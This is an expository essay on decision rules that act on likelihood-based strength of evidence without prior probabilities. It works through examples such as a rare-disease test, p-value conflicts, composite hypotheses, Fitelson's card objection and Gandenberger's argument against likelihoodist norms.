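# Deciding by strength of evidence without probabilities over hypotheses

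## The two rules and the terms needed to judge them

Decision theory is the study of how people choose, and how they should choose, when the result of an act depends on facts they do not know. In the standard theory, the chooser gives each hypothesis about those facts a probability, puts a value on each possible result, and takes the act with the highest average value, weighted by the probabilities. Some statisticians and philosophers have wanted rules that let the chooser work out which hypothesis the data favour, or how strongly, and act on that hypothesis without giving it a probability.

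Two simple rules base decisions on strength of evidence without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. Under the comparative rule, one acts as if the hypothesis with more evidence were true. Under the threshold rule, one acts on a hypothesis once the evidence for it, measured against a rival, passes a fixed value. It is disputed whether either rule can serve as a coherent theory of decision, and much of the dispute is about exactly what the rules take into account and what they leave out.

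### Decision tables and losses

A decision problem fits in a table with a row for each act and a column for each state of the world, meaning each way the relevant facts might be. The columns must exclude one another and together cover every possibility. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, takes the case of someone with an appointment, who can walk and arrive a little late, or catch a bus that will be early in light traffic and late in heavy traffic. He puts these numbers on the results, higher being better:

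| | Heavy traffic | Light traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the bus | −2 | 1 |
| Walk | −1 | −1 |

If heavy traffic has probability one half, the bus is worth 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5 on average and walking is worth −1, so the bus is better. The bus remains better as long as the probability of heavy traffic is below two thirds. Without probabilities, the table doesn't determine which act is better, because each act beats the other in one column.

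Statisticians usually write the entries as losses, which measure how bad an act turns out if a given hypothesis is true. Here, reversing the signs of the entries turns them into losses. The regret of an act is its loss minus the loss of the best act under the same hypothesis. Taking the bus in heavy traffic has a regret of 1, and walking in light traffic has a regret of 2.

Bradley sorts decision problems by how much the chooser knows. Under risk, the chooser knows the probabilities of the results; under uncertainty, the chooser can at least form a judgement of them; and under ignorance, the chooser knows nothing about the states. The problems considered here fall between uncertainty and ignorance. The chooser has observed data to which each hypothesis assigns a probability, but has no probability for any hypothesis.

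### Likelihoods, and the rules stated exactly

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true. In an example from Tokhadze's *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief* (2022), the hypothesis is that 25% of philosophy undergraduates are introverts, and a philosophy undergraduate picked at random turns out to be an introvert. The likelihood is 0.25, and two people can agree on that number even if they disagree strongly about how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand. A rival hypothesis that 50% are introverts has a likelihood of 0.5, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in the rival's favour.

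A likelihood is not the probability of a hypothesis. The hypothesis that every philosophy undergraduate is an introvert has a likelihood of 1 on the same data, the highest possible, but one introvert does not make it certain. The likelihoods of rival hypotheses also don't have to add up to 1 (these three add up to 1.75).

All three hypotheses are simple, meaning that each fixes the probability of every outcome. "The share is not 25%" is composite because it covers every other share, and those shares give the data different probabilities. Calculating a single likelihood for it requires weighting the shares, and the weights are in effect prior probabilities. The basic versions of both rules therefore compare only simple hypotheses.

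Suppose, then, that the chooser has a list of simple hypotheses, some data E, and a loss L(a, H) for every act a under every hypothesis H. To follow the comparative rule, with likelihood as the measure of evidence, the chooser

1. computes P(E|H), the probability of the data given the hypothesis, for each H on the list;
2. finds the hypothesis H* for which this number is largest;
3. takes the act with the smallest loss L(a, H*).

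The size of the lead makes no difference, and neither do the losses under any hypothesis except H*.

To follow the threshold rule, the chooser fixes a number r greater than 1 and acts on hypothesis A in preference to its rival B when

P(E|A) / P(E|B) ≥ r.

A complete statement of the rule includes a default for when the ratio falls short of r, such as carrying on as before or collecting more data. The choice of r can take the losses into account.

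The phrase "a fixed value" is ambiguous, which matters later. In *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist*, Gandenberger (2016) formulates a threshold principle for belief, on which there is some number r greater than 1 such that a rational agent believes A over B, at least to some degree, whenever the total evidence favours A over B by a factor of r or more. Tokhadze points out that r could be the same for every pair of hypotheses or could be set separately for each pair. For example, a doctor might demand a ratio of 8 before doing anything, or might demand 8 before prescribing a skin cream and 1,000 before operating. In the second case the threshold varies between problems, but within each problem it is still fixed before the data come in.

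Neither rule depends on likelihood being the right measure of evidence. Likelihoodists hold that likelihoods alone determine how strongly data support one hypothesis over another. Their central principle, the law of likelihood, is that data favour whichever hypothesis makes them more probable. Others measure evidence differently, and Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) observe in *E-values as statistical evidence* that no single notion of evidence has satisfied everyone.

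### A positive test for a rare disease

The statistician Richard Royall separated three questions a person with data might ask: what the data are evidence for, what to believe, and what to do. The philosopher Deborah Mayo disputes this division, but acknowledges in *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014) that many statisticians and philosophers with quite different views have accepted it.

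Tokhadze applies the questions to a medical test that is positive for 95% of people who have a certain skin disease and 5% of people who do not. If a patient tests positive, the likelihood ratio of "sick" to "healthy" is 0.95/0.05 = 19. A likelihoodist would answer the question about the data by saying that the positive result strongly favours the hypothesis that the patient is sick.

What to believe is another matter. The link between evidence and belief is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use here in its odds form:

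posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival before the data, P(A)/P(B). The posterior odds are the same ratio after the data E, P(A|E)/P(B|E). Suppose one person in 10,000 has the disease. The prior odds of "sick" are then 1 to 9,999. A positive result multiplies them by 19, so the posterior odds are 19 to 9,999 and the posterior probability is 19/10,018, or about 0.2%. Counting people gives the same answer. Of a million people, 100 have the disease and 95 of them test positive, while 999,900 don't have it and 49,995 of them test positive, so nearly everyone with a positive result is healthy.

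The test is decent. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 19, but those odds started very low. If a patient's results on repeated tests were independent given the true state of health, three positives would bring the probability of disease to about 41%, and a fourth would bring it to 93%. If more than one person in twenty had the disease, a single positive result would make it more likely than not.

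The question of what to do brings in the losses. Say that treating a healthy person does 1 unit of harm and leaving a sick person untreated does 10:

| | Sick | Healthy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat | 0 | 1 |
| Do not treat | 10 | 0 |

A doctor who follows the comparative rule treats the patient, because "sick" has the higher likelihood and treatment has the smallest loss for a sick patient. A doctor with a threshold of 8 does the same. A doctor with a threshold of 32 uses the default, which might be a second test. A doctor who minimises expected loss with the posterior probability sends the patient home, because the expected loss is about 0.998 for treating and about 0.019 for not treating. If the drug were nearly harmless, doing only 0.001 units of harm to a healthy person, treating would have the lower expected loss and this doctor would treat too. Tokhadze makes the same point without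 numbers, saying that one can reasonably prescribe a harmless medicine even when the prior is only roughly known.

The followers of the comparative rule and of a given threshold would do exactly the same if one person in three had the disease.

### Why anyone would do without a prior

In the medical case there is little reason to ignore the prior, since it comes from counting patients. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science who defends likelihood methods and whom Tokhadze quotes at length, says that one should be a Bayesian where evidence supports the prior. The two rules are attractive for theories such as general relativity or Darwin's theory of evolution, where no frequency could tell us the prior probability. Sober remarks that we could get such a prior if God had picked the true theories by drawing balls from an urn and we knew the urn's make-up, but nobody thinks that theories become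 true in this way.

The best-known candidate for a general principle to fill the gap is the principle of indifference, which gives all the hypotheses the same probability if the evidence favours none of them over any other. Likelihoodists have two complaints about it, which Tokhadze illustrates with quantum gravity. First, the principle needs a complete list of hypotheses, but physicists have worked out only a few theories of quantum gravity, and no one thinks these are all the possible ones. Second, adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of these", completes the list, but the probabilities then depend on how finely the list is divided. With three theories and the catch-all, each gets a probability of 1/4. Splitting a fourth theory off from the catch-all changes each probability to 1/5 without any new evidence about gravity.

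Subjective Bayesians accept a scientist's own degrees of belief as priors. Many people think this is what is wrong with Bayesian methods. Gandenberger, who ultimately rejects likelihoodism, says one of the main reasons it appeals to people is that they want to avoid such priors.

The odds form reduces the difficulty a little because it contains only the ratio of the priors. One may be able to judge that two theories are about equally probable at the start without knowing how probable either is. Tokhadze gives an example from neuroscience. People mostly approve of flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five, but mostly object to pushing a person off a bridge to save five. In brain scans, cases like pushing produced relatively more activity in regions associated with automatic emotional responses. Tokhadze argues that these data are more probable if the difference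 in verdicts comes from emotion than if it comes from a single moral rule that happens to give different verdicts, and that one can therefore conclude that the emotional explanation is more probable without having a prior for either. When the prior odds are close to 1, the posterior odds are close to the likelihood ratio, and the hypothesis favored by the comparative rule is also the more probable one. Tokhadze grants that in many other cases no one can estimate even the ratio of the priors without relying on personal opinion.

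Outside statistics, the idea has appealed to some lawyers. Some statistical inferences seem an improper basis for a verdict even when the statistics are reliable. An example is inferring what one person did on a particular occasion from how often members of their group are violent. Sullivan (2019) argues that theories in which courts assess the probability of a claim cannot explain why such inferences seem improper, and proposes that ideal fact-finding applies likelihood reasoning.

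### What coherence requires

Bayesians use "coherent" in a narrow sense that comes from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. He identified a degree of belief with a betting price, and called a person's degrees of belief coherent if no set of bets at those prices guarantees the person a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out two theorems that connect coherence with probability. Prices that violate the probability axioms always allow a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss, and prices that obey the axioms never do, given suitable limits on the bets.

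This definition doesn't apply directly to someone who follows the comparative rule, because they have no degrees of belief in the hypotheses. Any fault has to show up in their choices. In the wider sense that suits such rules, coherence means passing four tests.

*Transitivity* requires that a chooser who considers B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also considers C at least as good as A. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, both times because of the prestige. But the academic prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because it pays so much more. A dean who charges $20 for each change of contract can move this person from the full professorship to the assistant post, then to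 the associate post, and then back to the full professorship, leaving them $60 poorer.

One act *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. A coherent chooser never takes a dominated act. In a table in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a stroll with an umbrella is comfortable in both rain and dry weather, so it dominates an odd act that brings a miserable wet stroll in both. It does not dominate a stroll without an umbrella, which is more comfortable if the day stays dry.

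*Avoidance of sure loss.* A sure loss is a set of bets, each acceptable to the chooser, that together lose money whatever is true. *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement on Bayesian epistemology in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a minimal example in which someone pays 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if a statement is true, and another 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. They spend $1.02 and get back exactly $1. To test a rule without probabilities, we examine the bets that a follower of the rule would take.

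*Keeping to a plan.* A coherent chooser does not adopt a plan and then abandon it midway when nothing unforeseen has happened. Gustafsson describes a chooser with the academic's circular preferences who holds A and can trade it for C, and then C for B, for free. The chooser plans to make both trades and stop at B, although a third trade, B for A at a small charge, will also be available. The chooser prefers A to B by more than the charge, so on reaching B they abandon the plan and make the third trade. They end up paying for A, which they could have kept for free.

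## Measures of evidence that need no prior probability

The comparative rule and the threshold rule both require a number for how strongly the data support a hypothesis. If all the hypotheses are simple, one can calculate several such numbers without a prior. Support for composite hypotheses is harder to measure, and many practical questions involve them. For example, a doctor usually wants to know whether a drug works, not whether it cures exactly 62% of patients.

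### The likelihood ratio and its logarithm

Under the law of likelihood, data E favour a simple hypothesis A over a simple hypothesis B exactly when P(E|A) is greater than P(E|B), and the ratio P(E|A)/P(E|B) measures how strongly they favour A.

Rohde (2004), in *Statistics, Likelihood and Evidence*, gives the ratio a scale by imagining two urns, one with only white balls and one with half white and half red. Someone draws balls from one of the urns, putting each ball back before drawing the next. Each white ball doubles the ratio in favour of the all-white urn. Rohde calls a ratio of 8 (three white balls in a row) moderately strong evidence and a ratio of 32 (five in a row) strong evidence. These labels are conventions, but a given ratio means the same thing in every problem, since a ratio of 5 multiplies anyone's prior odds by 5.

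Each independent piece of data multiplies the likelihood ratio by a factor, so it adds to the ratio's logarithm. The statistician I. J. Good called this logarithm the weight of evidence. In base 2, each white ball has a weight of 1, and a threshold of 8 on the ratio becomes a threshold of 3 on the weight. Taking logarithms never changes which hypothesis is better supported, so both rules lead to the same decisions on either scale. But Good often compared a hypothesis with its negation, and that comparison needs no prior only if the negation is a simple hypothesis, as it is when there are just two urns.

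Under the likelihood principle, which people often confuse with the law of likelihood, two sets of data are equivalent as evidence if the likelihoods they give to the hypotheses differ only by a constant factor. Suppose a coin lands tails 3 times in 12 tosses. Ann had planned to toss it 12 times, and Ben had planned to toss until the third tail. If the chance of tails is t, the probability of the result is 220t³(1 − t)⁹ under Ann's plan and 55t³(1 − t)⁹ under Ben's. The 220 and the 55 cancel in any likelihood ratio, so by the likelihood principle Ann and Ben have the same evidence about t.

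Bayesians also accept the likelihood principle, because the constants cancel in Bayes' theorem. The law of likelihood goes further and gives a measure of how strong the evidence is. In *Two Principles of Evidence and Their Implications*, Gandenberger (2015) calls the law a "near-corollary" of the principle and offers a new proof of the principle from axioms.

### The p-value

The p-value of a hypothesis also needs no prior. It is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming the hypothesis is true. In a significance test, one rejects the hypothesis if the p-value is no higher than the significance level, often 0.05.

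The p-value conflicts with the likelihood principle because it depends on results that did not occur. Assuming the coin is fair, Ann calculates the probability of 3 or fewer tails in 12 tosses, which is 0.073. Ben, under the same assumption, calculates the probability of needing 12 or more tosses to get 3 tails, which is 0.033. At a significance level of 0.05, Ben rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair and Ann doesn't, although they saw the same tosses.

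Ann and Ben at least agree about which way the evidence points. A test can also reject the hypothesis that the data favour. Rohde describes a test of size 0.05, meaning a significance level of 0.05, that rejects a hypothesis when the data are ten times more probable under it than under its rival. These numbers fit the description:

| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability under A | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
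| Probability under B | 0 | 0.004 | 0.996 |

A statistician wants the best chance of rejecting A when B is true, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting A when A is true. The statistician will therefore reject A if either result 2 or result 3 occurs. Rejecting A only on result 3 would give a 1% chance of rejecting it when it is true. Rejecting it on result 2 as well raises that chance to 5%, and raises the chance of detecting B from 99.6% to 100%. But if result 2 occurs, the statistician rejects A even though the data favour A by a factor of 10.

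Rohde's other example looks more like ordinary research. In 30 independent trials, the chance of success is either 1/4 or 3/4. The best test of size 0.05 rejects 1/4 if there are 12 or more successes. But exactly 12 successes are 729 times as probable if the chance is 1/4 as if it is 3/4. With 15 successes, the likelihoods are equal, but the p-value for 1/4 is 0.003.

Rohde concludes that the size of a test and its power (the probability of rejecting the hypothesis when its rival is true) do not measure strength of evidence. That seems right for comparing two hypotheses, but a p-value can help show that both fit badly, which the likelihood ratio does not. The probability of exactly 15 successes is about 0.002 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1, but the probability is about 0.14 if the chance of success is 1/2. The p-value of 0.003 is a reason to look for a third hypothesis.

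### Evidence spaces

Halpern and Pucella, in *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods*, put likelihoods on a scale from 0 to 1, using a method of the statistician Glenn Shafer. An evidence space consists of a list of hypotheses of which exactly one is true, a set of possible observations, and, for each hypothesis, a probability for every observation. The normalised likelihood of a hypothesis h, given an observation, is

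w(h) = P(observation|h) / (sum of P(observation|h′) over every h′ on the list).

In one example, Alice has a double-headed coin and Bob has a fair one. Zoe tosses one of the two coins, and Charlie sees it land heads without knowing whose coin it is. The likelihoods are 1 for Alice's coin and 1/2 for Bob's, which normalise to 2/3 and 1/3.

Normalised likelihoods add up to 1, but like ordinary likelihoods they are not probabilities of the hypotheses. If Charlie had a prior, he could multiply it by the normalised likelihoods and rescale the results to add up to 1, which gives the same posterior as Bayes' theorem.

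Normalising doesn't change the ratio of two hypotheses' likelihoods, so it doesn't affect the comparative rule, but it can change whether a hypothesis passes a threshold on the normalised likelihood. If Zoe might also have tossed a double-headed coin belonging to Carol, the normalised likelihood of Alice's coin falls from 2/3 to 2/5, although its ratio to Bob's is still 2.

### Composite hypotheses

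Suppose five tosses of a coin produce no heads. Rohde compares three hypotheses about the chance of heads:

| Chance of heads | Likelihood |
| --- | --- |
| 1/4 | 243/1024 |
| 1/2 | 32/1024 |
| 3/4 | 1/1024 |

The data favour 1/4 over 1/2 by a factor of 7.6, and 1/2 over 3/4 by a factor of 32. Rohde says the law of likelihood doesn't apply to composite hypotheses, so it can't be used to determine whether the data favour 1/2 over "1/4 or 3/4".

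One way to extend the law to a composite hypothesis is to average the likelihoods. With equal weights on 1/4 and 3/4, the average is 122/1024, and the data favour the composite hypothesis by a factor of 3.8. With a weight of 5% on 1/4 and 95% on 3/4, the average is about 13/1024, and the data favour 1/2 by a factor of 2.4. The favoured hypothesis changes when the weight on 1/4 crosses 31/242, or about 13%. These weights are the prior probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, given that one of them is true.

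The maximum rule needs no weights. It gives a composite hypothesis the highest likelihood of any simple hypothesis it contains. Here that is 243/1024, so the data favour "1/4 or 3/4" over 1/2 by a factor of 7.6.

The disagreement can affect what someone does. Halpern and Pucella describe a robot that should stop if a wall is within 3 units and go forward otherwise. Its sensor gives the true distance with probability 1/2, and a distance one unit too short or one unit too long with probability 1/4 each. Suppose the wall is somewhere from 1 to 100 units away and the sensor reads 4. The far distance that fits best is 4 units, with a likelihood of 1/2, and the close distance that fits best is 3 units, with a likelihood of 1/4. The reading therefore favours going forward by a factor of 2 under the maximum rule. With equal weights, the average likelihood is about 0.083 for the 3 close distances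 and 0.0077 for the 97 far ones, so averaging favours stopping by a factor of about 11. Most of the far distances could not have produced the reading, which lowers their average.

If all 100 distances had the same prior probability, the probability that the wall is far would be 3/4 after the reading. The averaged likelihood is 11 times higher for "close", but "far" starts out 32 times more probable. So someone who averages with equal weights and then ignores the prior odds is using only part of the prior.

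The maximum rule has its own bias. It can never favour "fair" over "not fair" for a coin, because some chance of heads other than 50% always fits the data at least as well, or as nearly as well as one likes. If a coin lands heads 55 times in 100 tosses, the rule favours "not fair" by a factor of 1.65, because a chance of 55% fits slightly better than 50%. Averaging over all possible chances with equal weights instead favours "fair" by a factor of 4.9. Someone who combined the maximum rule with the comparative rule would treat nearly every coin as biased. A threshold of 8 would prevent this after 55 heads in 100. Hypotheses tailored to the data create a similar problem even when they are simple.

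Halpern and Pucella prefer to represent the uncertainty about the likelihood explicitly. In a variant of their example, Alice has two coins, one double-headed and one that lands heads with probability 3/4, and she picks which one to give Zoe. After one toss that lands heads, the normalised likelihoods are 4/9 for the double-headed coin, 1/3 for Alice's other coin and 2/9 for Bob's. The first two numbers should not be added to measure the evidence for "Alice's coin". Their sum, 7/9, is more than the 2/3 it had in the original example, when Alice's coin was certainly double-headed, even though her other coin is less likely to land heads.

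The sum is misleading. If the prior probability of Alice's coin is 1%, using 7/9 gives a posterior of about 3.4%, but the true posterior lies between 1.5% and 2.0%, however Alice chose between her coins. Halpern and Pucella instead compare each of her coins separately with Bob's, which gives a range from 3/5 to 2/3. They let the decision maker choose whether to act on the top of the range, the bottom or something else.

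### Schervish's requirement

In 1996 the statistician Mark Schervish proposed that if one hypothesis implies another, any measure of support must assign the second at least as much support as the first. For example, if a card is the ace of spades, it is black, so it would be strange for evidence to support "ace of spades" more than "black".

P-values can lead a test to reject a hypothesis while retaining another that implies it. In *Coherent Hypothesis Testing*, Fossaluza, Izbicki and colleagues (2017) describe a poll of 1,500 voters in which three candidates get 784, 711 and 5 votes. If no candidate has the support of more than half the electorate, then the leading candidate doesn't either. But the p-value is 0.084 for "no candidate has a majority" and 0.042 for "the leader has no majority". At a significance level of 0.05, one would reject the claim that the leader lacks a majority but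 retain the claim that every candidate lacks one.

The first p-value is double the second because it also counts samples in which the runner-up does as well as the leader did. Including these samples makes the poll look less extreme, but they are irrelevant to how well the hypothesis fits the votes actually reported.

Averaged likelihoods also fail. In the five tosses without heads, "1/4" implies "1/4 or 3/4", but averaging with equal weights gives the composite hypothesis only about half the likelihood. Statisticians call a ratio of such averages a Bayes factor. Fossaluza and colleagues found that both measures failed on data from a genetic study comparing people who had methamphetamine use disorder with people who did not:

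| | Same mix of genotypes in both groups | Same share of each gene variant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p-value | 0.152 | 0.069 |
| Bayes factor in favour | 6.63 | 0.28 |

Two groups with the same mix of genotypes must have the same share of each variant, so the right-hand column should never show less support than the left.

A reasonable defence of Bayes factors is that they measure how far the data change a probability rather than how high it ends up, and a narrow hypothesis can gain more probability than a broad one that contains it. This is a good reason to keep using them with prior odds, but it doesn't justify acting on them alone.

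The maximum rule passes, because adding simple hypotheses to a composite one can't lower its highest likelihood. In the election, the best-fitting division of the electorate under either hypothesis gives the leader exactly half the votes, so both have a relative likelihood of about 0.21. Posterior probability passes too, but it requires a prior. Likelihood ratios between simple hypotheses can't fail, because one simple hypothesis never implies a different one. Adding normalised likelihoods also passes, but it produced the misleading 7/9 for Alice's coins, so passing isn't enough to make a measure good.

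Fossaluza and colleagues prove that a set of tests avoids rejecting a hypothesis while accepting one that implies it if and only if the tests amount to applying one common cutoff to a measure that meets Schervish's requirement. If the cutoffs vary with the losses, even tests based on posterior probabilities can produce this pattern. In one of their examples, the hypothesis that a component's failure rate is at most 1 has a posterior probability of 0.51, and the hypothesis that the rate is either at most 1 or at least 2 has a posterior probability of 0.65. Someone who loses equally from both kinds of mistake about the narrower hypothesis accepts it, since 0.51 is above 1/2. If wrongly accepting the broader hypothesis carries four times the loss of wrongly rejecting it, the cutoff for that hypothesis is 4/5, and the same person rejects it. Each decision minimises expected loss, so the pattern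 comes from the unequal losses and not from bad evidence.

### Fitelson's objection

The philosopher Branden Fitelson gives a counterexample to the law of likelihood that uses only undisputed probabilities. Someone draws a card from a shuffled pack and truthfully reports that it is a spade. The probability of a spade is 1 if the card is the ace of spades and 1/2 if it is black, so under the law the report favours "ace of spades" over "black" by a factor of 2. Yet the report proves that the card is black, and leaves only a 1/13 probability that it is the ace of spades. Fitelson argues that data which prove one hypothesis but not another can't favour the unproved one.

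"Black" is composite, but the shuffled pack gives the weights for averaging over the black cards. Under the maximum rule, "black" ties with "ace of spades" because it includes that card. Good's comparison of each hypothesis with its negation ranks "black" higher. Its ratio is infinite because a spade is impossible if the card isn't black, while the ratio for "ace of spades" is 4.25.

A likelihoodist can reply that the law should apply only to hypotheses that exclude each other, as the columns of a decision table do. This rules out Fitelson's example, but not a similar one that compares "ace of spades" with "another black card". Of the 25 black cards other than the ace of spades, 12 are spades, so the report that the card is a spade favours "ace of spades" by 25/12, or about 2.1. Given that report, another black card is still 12 times as probable.

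I think the law is right about how the report changes the odds. The odds of the ace against another black card were 1 to 25 before the report and are 1 to 12 after it, so the report roughly doubled them. But anyone who followed the comparative rule and bet on the ace at even stakes would lose 12 times out of 13. Gandenberger replies to three other purported counterexamples and adds a new one that he finds harder to avoid, though he argues that it doesn't count against the law in typical applications.

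### Deriving likelihoods from rankings

Rohde takes the law of likelihood as an axiom. The economic theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived a similar ranking from judgements of plausibility in their 2003 paper *Inductive Inference: An Axiomatic Approach*. They consider someone who can rank hypotheses given any body of data, including imaginary ones in which the same observations occur more or fewer times. There are no probabilities at the start. Gilboa and Schmeidler (2002), in *Cognitive Foundations of Probability*, put four conditions on the rankings:

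1. *Order.* Given any body of data, the person can compare every pair of hypotheses, and the comparisons are transitive.
2. *Combination.* If A is at least as plausible as B given each of two bodies of data, it is at least as plausible given both together. If it is strictly more plausible given one of them, it is strictly more plausible given both together.
3. *The Archimedean condition.* If some body of data makes A strictly more plausible than B, enough repetitions of it will outweigh any other body of data.
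4. *Diversity.* For any four hypotheses, and any order one might put them in, some body of data ranks them strictly in that order.

If the rankings meet these conditions, there is a number v(H, x) for every hypothesis H and every type of observation x, such that the person ranks hypotheses by

the sum over x of n(x) × v(H, x),

where n(x) is the number of times x occurs. One can interpret v(H, x) as the logarithm of the probability of x if H is true. For independent observations, the sum is then the logarithm of the likelihood, and the person ranks hypotheses exactly as the law of likelihood would.

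The combination condition keeps any prior preference among the hypotheses out of the ranking. Suppose someone gives a simple theory A a head start of 3 units over a complicated theory B, and two bodies of data each favour B by 2 units. A is then ahead by 1 given either body of data alone, but B is ahead by 1 given both, which violates the condition. In *Simplicity and likelihood*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (2010) therefore replace it with a weaker condition that concerns different ways of splitting the same total data. With suitable changes to the other conditions, this adds a constant w(H) to each hypothesis's sum. The constant could measure simplicity or be the logarithm of a prior probability.

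This makes it hard to treat the 2003 result as an argument against priors. A Bayesian who gave every hypothesis on a finite list the same prior would get the same ranking. The combination condition is a reason to rank by likelihood if one finds it compelling, but someone who thinks simple theories should be favored before any evidence comes in has a reason to reject it.

Combination also fails when observations have to be considered together. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's medical example, symptom x or symptom y alone points to a common disease, but the two together point to a rare one. Two observations of x favour the common disease, and so do two of y, so by combination all four favour it. But the same four observations can be grouped into two pairs of x and y, each of which favours the rare disease, so by combination all four favour the rare disease. The condition suits independent observations,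 which each bear on the hypotheses separately.

Diversity is restrictive in a different way, because it rules out any list in which one hypothesis implies another. No data could make the stronger hypothesis more plausible than the weaker one, so the theorem does not settle how to treat composite hypotheses. Diversity even rules out a list of four possible biases for a coin, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, because no series of tosses can make 20% and 80% both more plausible than 40% and 60%. These biases can still be ranked by likelihood, but the theorem doesn't derive that ranking. The order condition is also strong, since people can't always compare two hypotheses. *Inductive inference with incompleteness* (Alon, Bavly and Gayer, 2022) allows for several ways of weighting the same data, which leaves some comparisons open.

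The theorem supports the comparative rule more than the threshold rule. Doubling every number v(H, x) leaves all rankings unchanged but turns the logarithm of 8 into the logarithm of 64. To set a threshold of 8, one therefore needs the probabilities that the hypotheses give to the data, or some other way to fix the scale.

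## Acting on the better supported hypothesis

In the medical example, a doctor who follows the comparative rule treats everyone who tests positive, although nearly all of them are healthy. To see what this policy costs, one can add up the harm over a million people, 100 of whom have the disease. Treating a healthy person does 1 unit of harm, as before, but the harm of leaving a sick person untreated now varies:

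| Harm of leaving a sick person untreated | Total if doctors treat nobody | Total if they treat those who test positive | Total if they treat everybody |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,000 | 50,045 | 999,900 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 54,995 | 999,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 5,049,995 | 999,900 |

In every row, the comparative rule leads doctors to treat only the people who test positive. If an untreated case does 10 units of harm, this policy is fifty times worse than ignoring the test results. If an untreated case does a million units, doctors should also treat the people who test negative, but under the rule they go untreated. The policy is the best of the three only when an untreated case does 1,000 units. The rule gives the same policy in all three rows because it uses only the order of the losses under the favoured hypothesis, and that order doesn't change.

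The comparative rule also never leads to a hedge, because it only selects acts that are best under one of the hypotheses. Suppose a second test is perfectly accurate, always leads to the right treatment, and has a loss of 0.01 units whether the patient is sick or healthy. If leaving a sick patient untreated has a loss of 10 units, a doctor who minimises expected loss orders this test after a positive result, since sending the patient home has an expected loss of 0.019. A follower of the comparative rule never orders it, because treating at once has a loss of 0 if the patient is sick, and sending them home has a loss of 0 if they are healthy. For the same reason, they would never buy insurance, which wastes money if the house doesn't burn down and is worse than a larger policy if it does.

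These faults also arise with ordinary hypotheses. Mayo (2018), in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*, recounts why the philosopher Ian Hacking gave up the law of likelihood, which he had put forward in 1965. An army captures an enemy tank at random and finds the serial number 2176. If the numbers start at 1 and the enemy has made N tanks, the probability of capturing this one is 1/N, provided N is at least 2,176. The best supported hypothesis is therefore that the enemy made exactly 2,176 tanks, the smallest number possible. It is better supported than 3,000 by a factor of only 1.4, but an army that followed the comparative rule would prepare for only 2,176 tanks, however disastrous it would be to meet more. An estimate of twice the serial number minus one, here 4,351, would be right on average over many such captures.

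### Hypotheses made to fit the data

Someone shuffles an ordinary-looking deck of cards and turns over the top card, which is the ace of diamonds. The probability of this was 1/52 if the deck is normal and 1 if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds. The card therefore favours the trick deck over the normal one by a factor of 52, well above the ratio of 32 that likelihoodists conventionally call strong evidence. If the card had been the four of clubs, it would have favoured a deck of 52 fours of clubs by the same factor.

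Richard Royall, the leading statistician among the likelihoodists, gave this example and admitted that even if the deck is normal, we will always claim to have strong evidence that it isn't. He thought people find this disturbing because they confuse evidence with belief. The card is strong evidence for the trick deck over the normal one, but too weak to overcome the very low probability most of us give that kind of trick deck.

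Bayes' theorem supports Royall's account of the evidence. Suppose someone thinks the deck is as likely to be a trick deck as a normal one, and thinks each of the 52 kinds of trick deck is equally likely. Each kind then has prior odds of 1 to 52 against the normal deck. Drawing the ace of diamonds multiplies the odds of the deck made up entirely of that card by 52, which makes them even, and eliminates the other 51 kinds. The probability of a normal deck is still one half, so the draw identifies which trick deck it would have to be but doesn't make it more probable that the deck is a trick deck.

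A follower of the comparative rule has no prior odds to offset the factor of 52, so they will act as if the deck were a trick deck whatever card appears. They know this before seeing the card, and if the deck is normal, they are certain to be wrong.

For almost any data, one can construct a rival hypothesis under which those data were certain. A sequence of n coin tosses has a probability of (1/2)ⁿ if the coin is fair, and a probability of 1 if that exact sequence was bound to occur. The statistician George Barnard observed in 1972 that one can always hypothesize that things had to turn out as they did. Anyone who considers this hypothesis and acts on the best supported one will always act on it, or on another that fits the data equally well.

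### Gandenberger's argument

The card example counts against acting on any lead, however small. One might hope that a large enough lead would be safe. Greg Gandenberger, the philosopher who formulated the threshold principle for belief, argues that no lead is large enough. Put together from his principle and from the outline in Gandenberger (2014), in *Why I Am Not a Methodological Likelihoodist*, the argument has five premises:

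1. An adequate methodology for science includes good norms for what to believe or do about hypotheses, as well as a measure of evidence.
2. A purely likelihoodist norm may use the likelihoods and nothing else.
3. Any good norm of this kind obeys the threshold principle: there is some ratio r that is always enough for believing one hypothesis over another.
4. For any r, there are situations in which the data are certain to favour some tailored hypothesis over a sensible one by a factor of r or more.
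5. It would be absurd to believe the tailored hypothesis over the sensible one in such a situation.

It follows that no purely likelihoodist norm is good, and *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist* extends the conclusion from belief to action.

The argument depends most on the third premise. The reason for this premise is that a norm based only on likelihoods can't treat two pairs of hypotheses differently if their likelihoods are the same. If a ratio of 1,000 is enough for one pair, it has to be enough for every pair. The only way to avoid naming a sufficient ratio is to say that no ratio is ever sufficient, and then the norm gives no guidance.

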